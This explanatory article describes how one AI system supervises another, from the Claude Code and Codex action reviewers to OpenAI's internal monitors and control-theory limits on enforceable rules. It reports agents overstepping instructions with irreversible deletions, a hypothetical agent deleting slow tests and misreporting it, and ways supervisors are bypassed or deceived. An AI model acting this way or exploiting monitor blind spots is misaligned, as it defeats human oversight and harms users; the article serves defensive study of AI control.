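# How one autonomous AI system supervises another: the types of machine-over-machine control

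## What counts as one machine controlling another

In machine-over-machine control, one autonomous system watches, limits or corrects another while both are running, without a person deciding each case. Engineers use it in road traffic, financial markets and robotics, and it has recently become common in programming with AI.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up a project. The agent is a language model that can run commands on the programmer's computer, and it proposes one that would permanently delete files that existed before the session. In the setting Anthropic calls auto mode, a second model, the classifier, first checks the command against a list of things to block. The list includes such deletions, according to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. The classifier blocks the command, and the agent receives the reason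 and can try something else. The software goes back to prompting the programmer for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such mistake inside the company. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a codebase), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a delete. The classifier should now block that command, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later incident in which the classifier stopped an agent whose queued deletions would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode became the default for several of Anthropic's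 subscription plans on 14 August 2026.

In *Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, the computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) calls such arrangements "IAS-to-IAS control structures", where IAS stands for intelligent autonomous system. She defines them as structures in which one autonomous system "monitors, constrains, or corrects another". In one of her examples, self-driving cars ask a computerised intersection manager for a slot to cross, and the manager grants or denies it. In another, surveillance systems look for signs of market abuse in the orders of trading algorithms, many of which now use machine learning themselves. An earlier paper, *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024), proposed regular automated audits, AI systems that monitor other AIs in real time and alert human operators, and spreading decisions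 over several systems so that no single system has the final say.

Dodig-Crnkovic gives examples but doesn't classify them. Her subject is responsibility and the habits that machines form in people, and she leaves the technical side of oversight to future research. Her examples differ a good deal. The intersection manager acts before a car moves and can keep it in place, whereas a surveillance system may act only after a trade. The three verbs in the definition are also broad enough to include a thermostat, since it constrains a heater. Deciding which cases belong requires a closer look at the words "control" and "autonomy".

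### The control loop

Cruise control is about the simplest example of control. The driver sets a speed, say 100 km/h. This is the specification, which is the rule, limit or goal that the controller checks the process against. The controlled process is the moving car. The controller measures the car's speed (the observation), compares it with the specification and adjusts the throttle (the action). This changes the speed, the controller measures it again, and the loop repeats. In symbols, the controller receives an output *y*, compares it with a target *r*, and chooses an input *u* that should bring *y* closer to *r*.

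The loop exists because of uncertainty. Antsaklis points out in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* that an engineer who knew every hill, gust and cold engine ahead could set the throttle positions in advance, without measuring anything. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and show that each part can fail by itself. Measurements can arrive late or distorted, the decision can stall, and the intervention can come at the wrong moment. They add a requirement from cybernetics, "requisite variety", which means that the controller needs enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbs the process. For example, a supervisor that can only answer yes or no has no response to a deletion that is already half done.

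In machine-over-machine control, the controlled process is itself a controller with its own loop. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, gives an example in which one agent runs the traffic lights at a junction. In each cycle, it measures the traffic and decides when to change the lights, within minimum and maximum times for each phase. A second agent watches the light controller over several cycles and widens or narrows the range between those times if long queues build up on red. The road network is the environment of the light controller, which is in turn the environment of the second agent.

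Molina also describes a self-driving car in which a route planner sends desired trajectories and speeds to a system that steers and brakes. The planner gives the lower system tasks, much as a passenger would, and does not change its settings. Both arrangements put one machine above another, but the upper machine intervenes differently in each.

### Autonomy

Antsaklis calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties in itself and its environment, "by itself, without external intervention". The term is relative, like "optimal", and means little unless the goals and uncertainties are specified. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Antsaklis sets the level of autonomy, *L*, equal to a measure of the set of goals multiplied by a measure of the set of uncertainties, so a car that can hold its lane in rain or sunshine has more autonomy than one that can do so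 only on a dry road.

Antsaklis counts help from other systems as external intervention, just like help from people. The coding agent is therefore highly autonomous with respect to the goal "finish the programming task", but less so once we add the goal "destroy nothing the user wanted to keep", because it sometimes needs the classifier to meet that goal. The agent and the classifier together may still manage both goals without outside help, so the autonomy of a network of machines has to be judged separately from the autonomy of each machine in it.

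Researchers disagree about where autonomy starts. Antsaklis considers a fixed feedback controller autonomous to a low degree. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, ranks five machines by the difficulty of their surroundings and goals: a thermostat, a driverless shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a soccer-playing robot and a self-driving car. He calls the thermostat automated but not autonomous, because it only switches on and off at two set temperatures, serves a fixed goal, and receives signals that need no interpretation. Casanovas and Noriega (2025), in *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains*, start from a similar distinction used in defence and cybersecurity studies, in which an automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous one can put together different courses of action and choose among them.

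Machines can be compared by degree, but deciding whether a second decision-maker is present requires a threshold. Here, an intelligent autonomous system is one that pursues goals under uncertainty by choosing its own actions, without step-by-step instruction. The supervisor monitors, constrains or corrects another system, and the supervised system is the one whose behaviour it watches or changes.

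### A test with four conditions

With those terms in place, a working test for machine-over-machine control has four conditions:

1. Two systems decide separately.
2. The supervisor applies a specification to the other system's behaviour.
3. There is a channel by which the supervisor's verdict can change what the other system does, or what follows from it.
4. No person decides each case.

Separate decisions are the hardest condition to establish because, as Molina notes, developers choose where one system ends and the next begins for their own convenience. A reasonable sign is that each system works from its own inputs and instructions, so that engineers can alter the supervisor without touching the supervised system. Requiring separate decisions excludes processes that decide nothing and ordinary programs with a built-in safety check. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate reviewer,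 and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains the reason for this separation. The main agent's job is to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

Requiring a specification excludes mere influence. A car that brakes makes the car behind it brake too, but it doesn't check that car's behaviour against any rule. Requiring a channel excludes systems that only observe, such as a program that scores another system's behaviour for an archive. The words "or what follows from it" cover supervisors that act late. For example, market surveillance might not undo a trade, but it can lead to an investigation or a suspended account.

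Because the test requires control without a person in each case, it excludes the ordinary permission prompt, where a human must approve the software's action. People still write the specification, choose the supervisor and handle the cases it passes up to them (escalation). Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within a sandbox that limits what the agent can touch. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of those and stopped to ask the user in 3, so a person decided at most three cases. The test doesn't settle who is responsible for the other 9,997.

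The supervisor also doesn't have to choose its own specification to meet the test. Chin and colleagues define control more ambitiously, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By their definition, whoever decided what to block would control Claude Code's deletions, and the classifier would be part of that party's equipment. They allow that an AI can itself be a party in control if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. The four conditions follow engineering usage, which is less demanding. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two international standards bodies, describes a controller as "a human or another external agent" and does not presuppose which of the two is in charge.

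### Hard cases

A thermostat switching a heater on and off does not count as one machine controlling another, because the heater decides nothing. The thermostat is the only decision-maker, and on Sifakis's view even it is not autonomous. Molina's traffic lights do count, though near the bottom of the range. The lower agent has fairly simple logic, but it chooses when to change the lights in traffic that nobody scripted.

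A fixed spending limit is a borderline case of one machine controlling another. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a payment card that declines anything above $500 a day. The arrangement has a specification and an effective channel, and no person looks at each purchase. But it lacks a second decision, because the card only compares the day's spending with the limit, and the person who chose $500 settled every case in advance. It seems best to treat the limit as a feature of the agent's environment, like a locked door. If another system raises or lowers the limit according to what the agent has been buying, the arrangement does count as machine control.

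Fixed rules fall outside the category, but they are still useful. In Claude Code, the user's own allow and deny rules generally apply before the classifier does. A user can also tell the agent "don't push" (don't send code to the shared server), and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the instruction stops working if it is lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Very simple backup controllers, which take over a machine when some reading crosses a threshold, raise the same doubt as the spending limit. They narrowly qualify because, once in charge, they choose a series of commands to suit the situation.

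A model that criticises its own draft does not normally count as one machine controlling another. The draft and the criticism come out of the same conversation, with the same goal and the same information, and nothing stops the model from approving its own work. Criticism from a separate call with its own instructions does count, even when the underlying model is identical, because the two calls differ in role and input. For example, the Codex reviewer is itself a Codex agent, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Claude Code can also use the session's own model as its classifier when the usual one is unavailable. The check may be less reliable in such cases, since two copies of one model may well fail on the same cases, a weakness known as correlated errors.

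A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, so that the training process can push that model towards higher scores. It nominally meets all four conditions. But if it is used only during training, it helps to make the supervised system and does not supervise it in operation, so it falls just outside control between running systems. A scoring model does count if it continues to adjust a system already in service.

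Two agents that bargain over a price don't control each other, because neither holds the other to a specification. Each affects what the other does, sometimes decisively, but each is seeking its own best deal. If they agree on terms and one of them has the job of checking delivery and withholding payment when the terms aren't met, that agent controls the other. The intersection manager also controls the cars, even though they send it requests as a bargainer might, because it answers them under a safety rule that binds them.

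A monitor whose alerts nobody reads does not count as controlling another machine, even if it was designed to, because its verdicts change nothing. It would count as soon as a person or another machine began to act on the alerts. A delay alone does not disqualify a monitor. If someone reads the log every Friday, the verdict can still change what happens next, though perhaps too late to be useful. This is the only case where the answer depends on how the workplace operates rather than on the machine.

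### Sorting the structures

Most existing scales of autonomy are little help in sorting the cases that count as one machine controlling another. Molina's scale, which resembles several others, measures how much the user intervenes. It runs from systems that only inform a user, through systems that need the user's confirmation for each action, to systems that work entirely alone. When no person decides each case, nearly every system falls in the top two levels.

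The supervisor's powers distinguish the structures better, because they determine what happens when it makes a mistake. If a monitor misses a bad action, the result is the same as having no monitor. A gate that wrongly refuses an action delays useful work, and a backup controller that takes over at the wrong moment can itself cause an accident. The classification below therefore starts with the supervisor's powers, then adds timing, rank, what the supervisor can see, and the kind of assurance behind it. It combines ideas from control engineering, computer security and AI safety, and is not an established standard.

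| Dimension | Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Report (monitor) | Observes and raises an alert; cannot itself stop or change an action | Market surveillance over trading algorithms |
| | Refuse (gate) | Approves or blocks a proposed action before it runs | Claude Code's classifier; the intersection manager |
| | Replace (safety filter, backup controller) | Substitutes a safe command for an unsafe one, or takes over | A simple autopilot that takes over a drone near the edge of its permitted airspace |
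| | Direct (manager) | Assigns tasks, permissions or targets | The route planner in Molina's self-driving car |
| | Modify (corrector) | Changes the other system's output, settings or training | The agent that resets the traffic lights' time margins |
| Timing | Before, during or after the action | When the verdict takes effect | A gate before; surveillance often after |
| Rank | Superior | Supervises without being supervised in return | The Codex reviewer |
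| | Equal | Each system checks the other | Shared decisions in which no system has the final say |
| View | From actions alone to internal workings | What information reaches the supervisor | User messages and commands, without the agent's explanations |
| Assurance | Proof | A mathematical argument that the limit holds, under stated assumptions | A filter with a proven safe region |
| | Measured rate | Observed shares of misses and false alarms | Model-based reviewers of coding agents |

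Each row describes a relation between systems, and one product can fit several rows. When Claude Code's main agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the same classifier checks the task description at the start, the helper's actions during the work, and the finished work. It can refuse the task at the start, but at the end it acts only as a monitor, because all it can do is attach a security warning to the helper's report.

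That example also shows why timing should have its own entry. *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) distinguishes control that aims to prevent violations or mistakes from control that aims to prevent damage after one has happened. A supervisor's power and timing tend to go together, since no supervisor can refuse an action that is already over. But a corrector may adjust a system before or after a task, and a monitor can raise an alert while someone else still has time to step in.

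Supervisors with exactly the same power can see different information. Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's Codex reviewer are both gates, but the Codex reviewer sees more. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its classifier so that they cannot sway it toward a bad decision. It also withholds command outputs, since files and web pages may contain hostile instructions. OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and relevant command outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. A lie in the visible messages could therefore mislead the Codex reviewer but would never reach Anthropic's classifier. However, Anthropic's classifier may lack the context to tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

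Proof supports stronger statements about a supervisor than measurement does, and Sifakis sketches how such a proof can work. The designer maps every state the environment can be in and marks the bad ones, then looks for a region that contains no bad state and that no event outside the agent's control can force it to leave. An agent that starts inside the region and takes only actions that keep it there will never reach a bad state. The guarantee depends on the quality of the map, and nobody can map a complex environment completely.

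There is no such map for a language model that judges other language models, so developers count its errors. When the classifier in auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If those 52 actions were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues, whose reviewer for Codex is of the same type, do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

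## What a supervisor can enforce with a given power

Even a supervisor that never misjudges an action cannot enforce every rule. For example, a gate can refuse a payment, but it can't make anyone send a receipt. Two theories describe which rules a supervisor can enforce with which powers. Control engineers developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for factories and communication networks. Computer scientists developed the theory of enforceable policies around 2000 for programs that can't be fully trusted. Researchers have begun to apply both theories to language-model agents.

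### Events that a supervisor can and cannot block

Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), describe a machine by the events it can produce, such as "part arrives" or "machine breaks down". A run is a string of events in order, and the machine's language, *L*, is the set of all strings it can physically produce. *L* also contains every prefix (beginning) of each string, because a machine that has produced three events must already have produced the first two.

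A supervisor can block the controllable events but not the uncontrollable ones, and it can't force any event to happen. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), a later survey by the same two authors, gives breakdowns and lost data packets as examples of uncontrollable events. After each event, the supervisor looks at the string of events so far and chooses which events to permit next. Its choice has to include every uncontrollable event.

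Now let *K* be the set of strings that a rule permits, K̄ the same set with all prefixes added, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. The rule is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

K̄Σᵤ is the set of strings made of a permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. Intersecting it with *L* leaves the strings that can occur, and all of these must still be permitted beginnings. This means that no uncontrollable event may take the machine from permitted to forbidden behaviour. Ramadge and Wonham prove that if *K* is not empty and contains all its prefixes, a supervisor can hold the machine to exactly *K* if and only if this condition holds.

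Suppose an agent can either search the web or open a folder of 100 files, one of which contains a password. After opening the folder, it can read one file and then stops. The supervisor can block the agent from opening the folder but not from reading any of the files in it. *L* has 103 strings: doing nothing, searching, opening the folder, and opening it and reading any one of the 100 files. The rule "never read the password" forbids only one of these, but it isn't controllable, because it permits "open" and the supervisor can't stop the agent from reading the password next.

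When a rule fails the condition, the supervisor can still enforce part of it. Combining two controllable sets of strings always gives another controllable set, so combining all those inside *K* gives the largest one. The supervisor that enforces this set is the least restrictive one that still keeps the rule. In the example, this supervisor has to block "open", which removes the one harmful string along with 100 harmless ones that also begin with "open". Only "do nothing" and "search" remain. If the agent started with the folder already open, the largest controllable set would be empty and no supervisor could keep the rule.

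The condition contains no probabilities, so the loss is the same whether the agent would read the password every time or once in a million runs. Changing the machine may therefore be better than changing the supervisor. If the owner moves the password to a separate folder, or requires permission each time it is read, all 102 harmless strings become available again.

A supervisor that blocks everything it can may be safe but useless, so Ramadge and Wonham usually also require that the machine can always finish its task. They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the supervisor can shut every door but one. The animals must never meet, and each must always be able to return to its starting room. In the least restrictive solution, the supervisor shuts one animal in its starting room as soon as the other leaves its own.

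Computing such a supervisor takes time polynomial in the number of states of the machine and the rule, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states.

### Halting, suppressing and inserting

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers a supervisor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. He proves that such a supervisor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules against something bad happening. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in the run, and nothing afterwards can repair it. To enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a file", for example, the supervisor only has to keep track of whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it tries to send a message.

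Some familiar rules are not safety properties. "The output reveals nothing about the password" depends on what the program would have output with a different password, which no single run can show. "Everyone who asks for access eventually gets it" can't be broken at any definite point, because access might still come later. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but the supervisor can't enforce it because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. The supervisor can enforce a limit of ten program steps, because halting the program stops the steps.

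Being a safety property is therefore necessary for a policy to be enforceable, but not sufficient. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a supervisor can prevent from those it can only observe, which is close to the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable events. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, also corrected problems in Schneider's account.

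Most gates on coding agents refuse an action and let the agent continue rather than halting it. Schneider points out that letting the supervisor notify the program instead of halting it does not make any more rules enforceable.

A shop may require its agent to issue a receipt after every payment, but a supervisor cannot reliably enforce this rule by halting the agent. If the supervisor allows a payment, the agent may stop before issuing the receipt, and halting it then would only make the violation permanent. If the supervisor refuses the payment, it also blocks agents that would have issued the receipt. Schneider discusses a similar case and gives a weaker rule that halting can enforce: after taking a payment, the seller's only permitted action is to provide the service, though a seller who keeps the money and does nothing still obeys the rule.

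*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the supervisor more powers by treating it as an editor of the program's actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of these. The supervisor must be sound, meaning that its output obeys the rule. It must also be transparent, meaning that a run which already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning, because otherwise it could enforce any rule by letting nothing through.

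An edit automaton can enforce the receipt rule by holding back the payment until the agent issues the receipt, then releasing both in the right order. If the receipt never comes, the automaton does not release the payment. This enforcement is transparent as long as a slightly late payment counts as equivalent to a prompt one.

But the receipt may have to include the bank's transaction number. Then the agent can't write the receipt until the payment has gone through, and the supervisor won't release the payment until it has the receipt. For programs that need a result before they can continue, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard called precise enforcement, under which every action of a valid run must pass before the next one arrives. If the program can take any actions in any order, the extra powers add nothing under this standard, and all these automata can enforce only safety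 properties. This is because the supervisor has to alter a run that is invalid so far, and then can't pass the run through unchanged if a later action makes it valid.

Language-model agents are often in this position, because the result of one tool call determines the next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar limit for gates that decide before an irreversible action. For example, such a gate cannot enforce the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", although an edit automaton can. Letting the gate substitute a safer action does not allow it to enforce any more rules, though it may preserve more useful work.

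Suppressing and inserting actions are more useful powers where delays and duplicates do no harm, and each can then enforce rules that the other can't. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of the San Francisco cable car, where a passenger has to show a ticket either before or after boarding. A supervisor that can insert actions has the passenger show the ticket on boarding, and showing it again later is redundant. A supervisor that can only suppress actions would have to turn away passengers who were about to show their tickets.

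The other example is a system that requires an authenticated login and ignores an unauthenticated one just before it. The supervisor can suppress the unauthenticated login. Inserting an authenticated one doesn't work, because the user may then also log in properly, and the system doesn't treat two authenticated logins as one.

### When the supervisor sees only some events

A supervisor that can't see every event has to make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it. The rule must therefore also be observable, meaning that it never requires the supervisor to allow an event after one history and block it after another that looks identical. A supervisor can achieve exactly the desired behaviour if and only if that behaviour is both controllable and observable. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates this basic result and also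 covers supervisors that can force events.

In a variant of the example with the folder of 100 files, the agent may read the password as long as it sends no email afterwards. The supervisor can block emails, but it sees only that the agent opened the folder, not which file it read. To enforce the rule, it has to block all emails from then on, even if the agent read one of the 99 harmless files. With a log of the files read, the supervisor would need to block emails only if the agent had read the password, and it would need no new power to block.

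The same limit applies to Claude Code's classifier, which doesn't receive command outputs. It can't enforce "deploy only if the last test passed" exactly unless the test result reaches it some other way. Withholding the outputs shields the classifier from hostile instructions but also reduces the number of rules it can enforce.

A supervisor that sees only part of what the machine does can keep track of all the states the machine might be in. According to *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025), it can narrow this set by ruling out sequences of events that its own decisions have prevented. A machine with only 30 states has about a billion possible sets of states. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the control problem is easy to solve when the supervisor sees everything but intractable in general when it doesn't.

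### What the proofs assume

These results are about models. They apply to a real system only if the model is correct, the rule is precise, every relevant action must pass through the supervisor (complete mediation), and the supervised program can't tamper with the supervisor. Schneider warns that a program may have many channels for sending a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The rule "no sending after reading a file" covers only the channels that the designer has found and listed.

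Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply Ramadge and Wonham's theory to an agent that releases software, and give examples of how the assumptions can fail:

- The supervisor's records start with an approval that no human gave.
- The software that interprets the agent's requests mistakes a command to delete the production database for one that deletes a test copy.
- The list of forbidden states leaves out leaked credentials.
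- The agent reaches the deployment service directly from a command line, without going through the supervisor.
- An incident freezes all releases, but nobody tells the supervisor.

They consider the interpreting software the part most prone to error in practice.

The proofs do not assume that the language model behaves well. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states that its guarantee depends on the supervisor intercepting every relevant effect and identifying it correctly, and not on how the model behaves. The guarantee therefore still holds if an attacker has taken control of the model.

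Language-model agents make the other assumptions harder to meet. Conventional security policies usually cover a fixed list of actions, such as an operating system's calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents have no such list, because they combine tools as they go and can visit any web address. People also tend to write the rules in ordinary language. Existing systems typically ask a language model to translate them into a formal policy, and nobody validates the translation, so even a supervisor that enforces its policy perfectly may be enforcing the wrong rule.

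Even a correct policy may not cover the content of an action. Gu and Zhu's supervisor can guarantee that every deployment has its own approval, but not that the approved software has no backdoor. They leave finding backdoors to separate checks and human review.

### Applying the theories to language-model agents

Gu and Zhu treat the agent's tool calls as controllable, and tool results, human decisions and incidents as uncontrollable. Their supervisor keeps its records in a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce marks. An approval adds one mark and a deployment uses it up, so the agent can't use the same approval twice, even if an injected instruction persuades it to try.

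Their release agent must never publish during a freeze. Once a rollout starts, the deployment system completes it automatically, even if an incident freezes releases in the meantime. Starting the rollout therefore poses the same problem as opening the folder. Gu and Zhu calculate that no safe supervisor can allow any deployment. They fix this by splitting the rollout into two steps. The software first waits in a staging area, and publishing it is a separate step that the supervisor can refuse. The agent can then deploy, and the supervisor has to exclude only 2 of the 32 possible states.

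Gu and Zhu also find a problem that the original theory doesn't have. A blocked event in a factory just doesn't happen, but a language model receives the refusal as an error and may try again, which takes another call to the model. The least restrictive supervisor can therefore block the agent most often. Suppose an agent has an even chance of choosing a route on which 99% of its requests are for a forbidden action. By Gu and Zhu's formula, the agent needs 51 calls on average under a supervisor that allows this route, but only 2 under a stricter one that closes it off. This calculation depends on an estimate of how the agent behaves. If the estimate is wrong, the supervisor may waste calls, but it remains safe.

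*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead requires each request to come with a proof that it satisfies the contract. The supervisor only checks the proof, which a separate program can produce. Schneider had already discussed a similar method for ordinary programs, where checking a proof before the program runs makes supervision during the run unnecessary. Other work, including *VIGIL* (2026), enforces written rules on agents' actions as they happen.

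Some rules can't be made precise enough for these methods. One of Ray's examples is a ban on emailing personal information to people who aren't on an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding what counts as personal information requires a judge, which sometimes makes mistakes. Ray shows how to set the judge's threshold so that its miss rate stays below a chosen target, if future violations resemble the examples used to set it.

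The guarantee can require blocking many harmless instructions. With a target miss rate of 5%, the method made all 23 of the models Ray tested block everything. This is weak evidence about the models, because Ray had only 35 examples of violations and used half of them at a time, fewer than the 19 the method needs to certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect judge. With a target of 10%, one mid-sized model, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

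Ray also ran a small agent 949 times with and without a gate. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate intervened on 12% of calls and had no clear effect on attacks. These models are small by current standards, and a better judge might well do less damage. But blocking an action also changed what the agent did next, and better judgement may not remove this effect. As a result, when Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. He proves that records of an agent running without a gate cannot, in general, show how well a gate will work.

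## Monitors that watch and report

A monitor can only report, so it cannot enforce rules by itself. If a coding agent deletes a customer database, an alert may lead an engineer to restore a backup or revoke the agent's access, but the deletion has already happened.

A monitor's false alarms take up a reviewer's time but don't interrupt the agent's work, so it is practical to run a monitor over everything an agent does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another, alongside traditional security monitoring.

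### From record to alert

A monitor starts from a record of what the agent did, which can include its actions (such as commands), its outputs (such as messages to the user), its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the activity inside its neural network. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow set of tests, and the agent deletes the three slowest. The commands show the deletion but not the reason for it, and the agent may tell the programmer only that the tests now finish sooner. The written reasoning may show whether the agent judged the tests redundant or deleted them only to get a better time.

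*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning is also typically easier to monitor. But Shlegeris, Steinberger, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) caution in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading the reasoning is imperfect, like every other known method of overseeing AI, and lets some misbehaviour through.

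Engineers can monitor the network's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier that combines the numbers the network produces as it works into a score, using weights fitted to labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. A probe needs little extra computation because the network has already produced the numbers. A monitor built on a language model needs more computation. It receives the record and instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a severity level.

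The developer then chooses a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70, a session that scores 69 triggers no alert. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises the catch rate, the share of bad sessions the monitor flags. It also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that flags every session has a catch rate of 100%.

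Finally, the alert has to reach someone who can act on it. Collecting the record, scoring it and getting a response all take time. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run 180 during a half-hour delay.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

By March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents inside the company. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The system passed more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes, which is quick enough to limit the damage from a long-running problem but not to stop a single bad command. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before an action, which would turn the monitor into a gate.

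According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had run for five months by then and covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The company's safety oversight and security teams reviewed these cases.

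Even if there were only 20 million trajectories, each a single conversation, a thousand moderate alerts would mean the monitor flagged about 1 in 20,000 conversations at that level. False alarms at that level must be at least as rare, so the teams could plausibly review every case. The figure doesn't measure how many bad conversations the monitor missed.

OpenAI has some evidence on how often its monitor misses incidents. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, as well as others they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice, and an incident that is obvious to a busy programmer is probably obvious to a monitor too. The comparison therefore can't measure how often the monitor misses behaviour that people also miss.

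The absence of top-severity alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor caught half of all scheming conversations, and its misses were independent, there would be only a 3% chance that five such conversations all got past it. But the misses might not be independent, because a monitor that misses a strategy once may miss it every time.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, separate several claims that a developer might make about its monitors. These include that the monitors cover all internal uses of the agents, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. OpenAI's figures are strongest on coverage. The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, so it isn't a random sample of the traffic, and behaviour there might differ from behaviour elsewhere.

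Trusting the monitors is a harder problem, because OpenAI uses its own models to watch its own models. A monitor might share the agent's blind spots, or even its aims. OpenAI runs several different monitors over each trajectory, including older models, which helps if they don't all fail on the same cases. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company to test such claims, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

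By October, OpenAI was also testing its monitors more directly. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. Because the testers know which cases are bad, such tests can measure what share of them the monitors catch, although a simulated attack may not resemble a real one.

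### Surveillance of algorithmic trading

Financial markets used machines to monitor other machines long before coding agents existed. A surveillance system at an exchange or trading firm receives orders, changes, cancellations and trades, each with a time and an account, and checks them for patterns that suggest market abuse.

One such pattern is spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders they don't intend to fill. Suppose an algorithm offers 50,000 shares for sale just above the current price. Other traders expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The algorithm buys 2,000 shares at the lower price and cancels its large offer a second later. A surveillance system can score this sequence by the size of the cancelled orders, how long they lasted, whether the account traded in the opposite direction, and how often the pattern recurs. Simple systems compare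 each measure with a fixed limit. Systems that use machine learning can instead compare the sequence with past cases, or with the usual behaviour of that account and similar ones.

Legitimate trading algorithms also cancel most of their orders. A market maker, which continually offers to buy and sell, has to withdraw its old offers every time the price moves, so an alert is only a reason to investigate. A compliance analyst usually looks at the orders first, and European Union rules require trading venues to report suspicious ones to the regulator. Any fine or suspension may come long after the trade.

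Market surveillance systems usually have only the orders to analyze, and nothing like a coding agent's written reasoning. But US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel orders. Analysts can look for that intent in a human trader's messages or in the code of a hand-written algorithm. If an algorithm has learned from data that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, there may be no message or line of code that shows intent.

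Regulators have described the use of AI in both trading and market surveillance. The Dutch financial markets authority, the AFM, estimated in 2023 that 80–100% of the trading algorithms at Dutch proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, used machine learning. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, reported that firms were using AI to improve surveillance and compliance, particularly against money laundering and terrorist financing. Neither finding includes a catch rate for market abuse, which would be difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of the abusive trades in a real market.

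### Catch rates and false alarms

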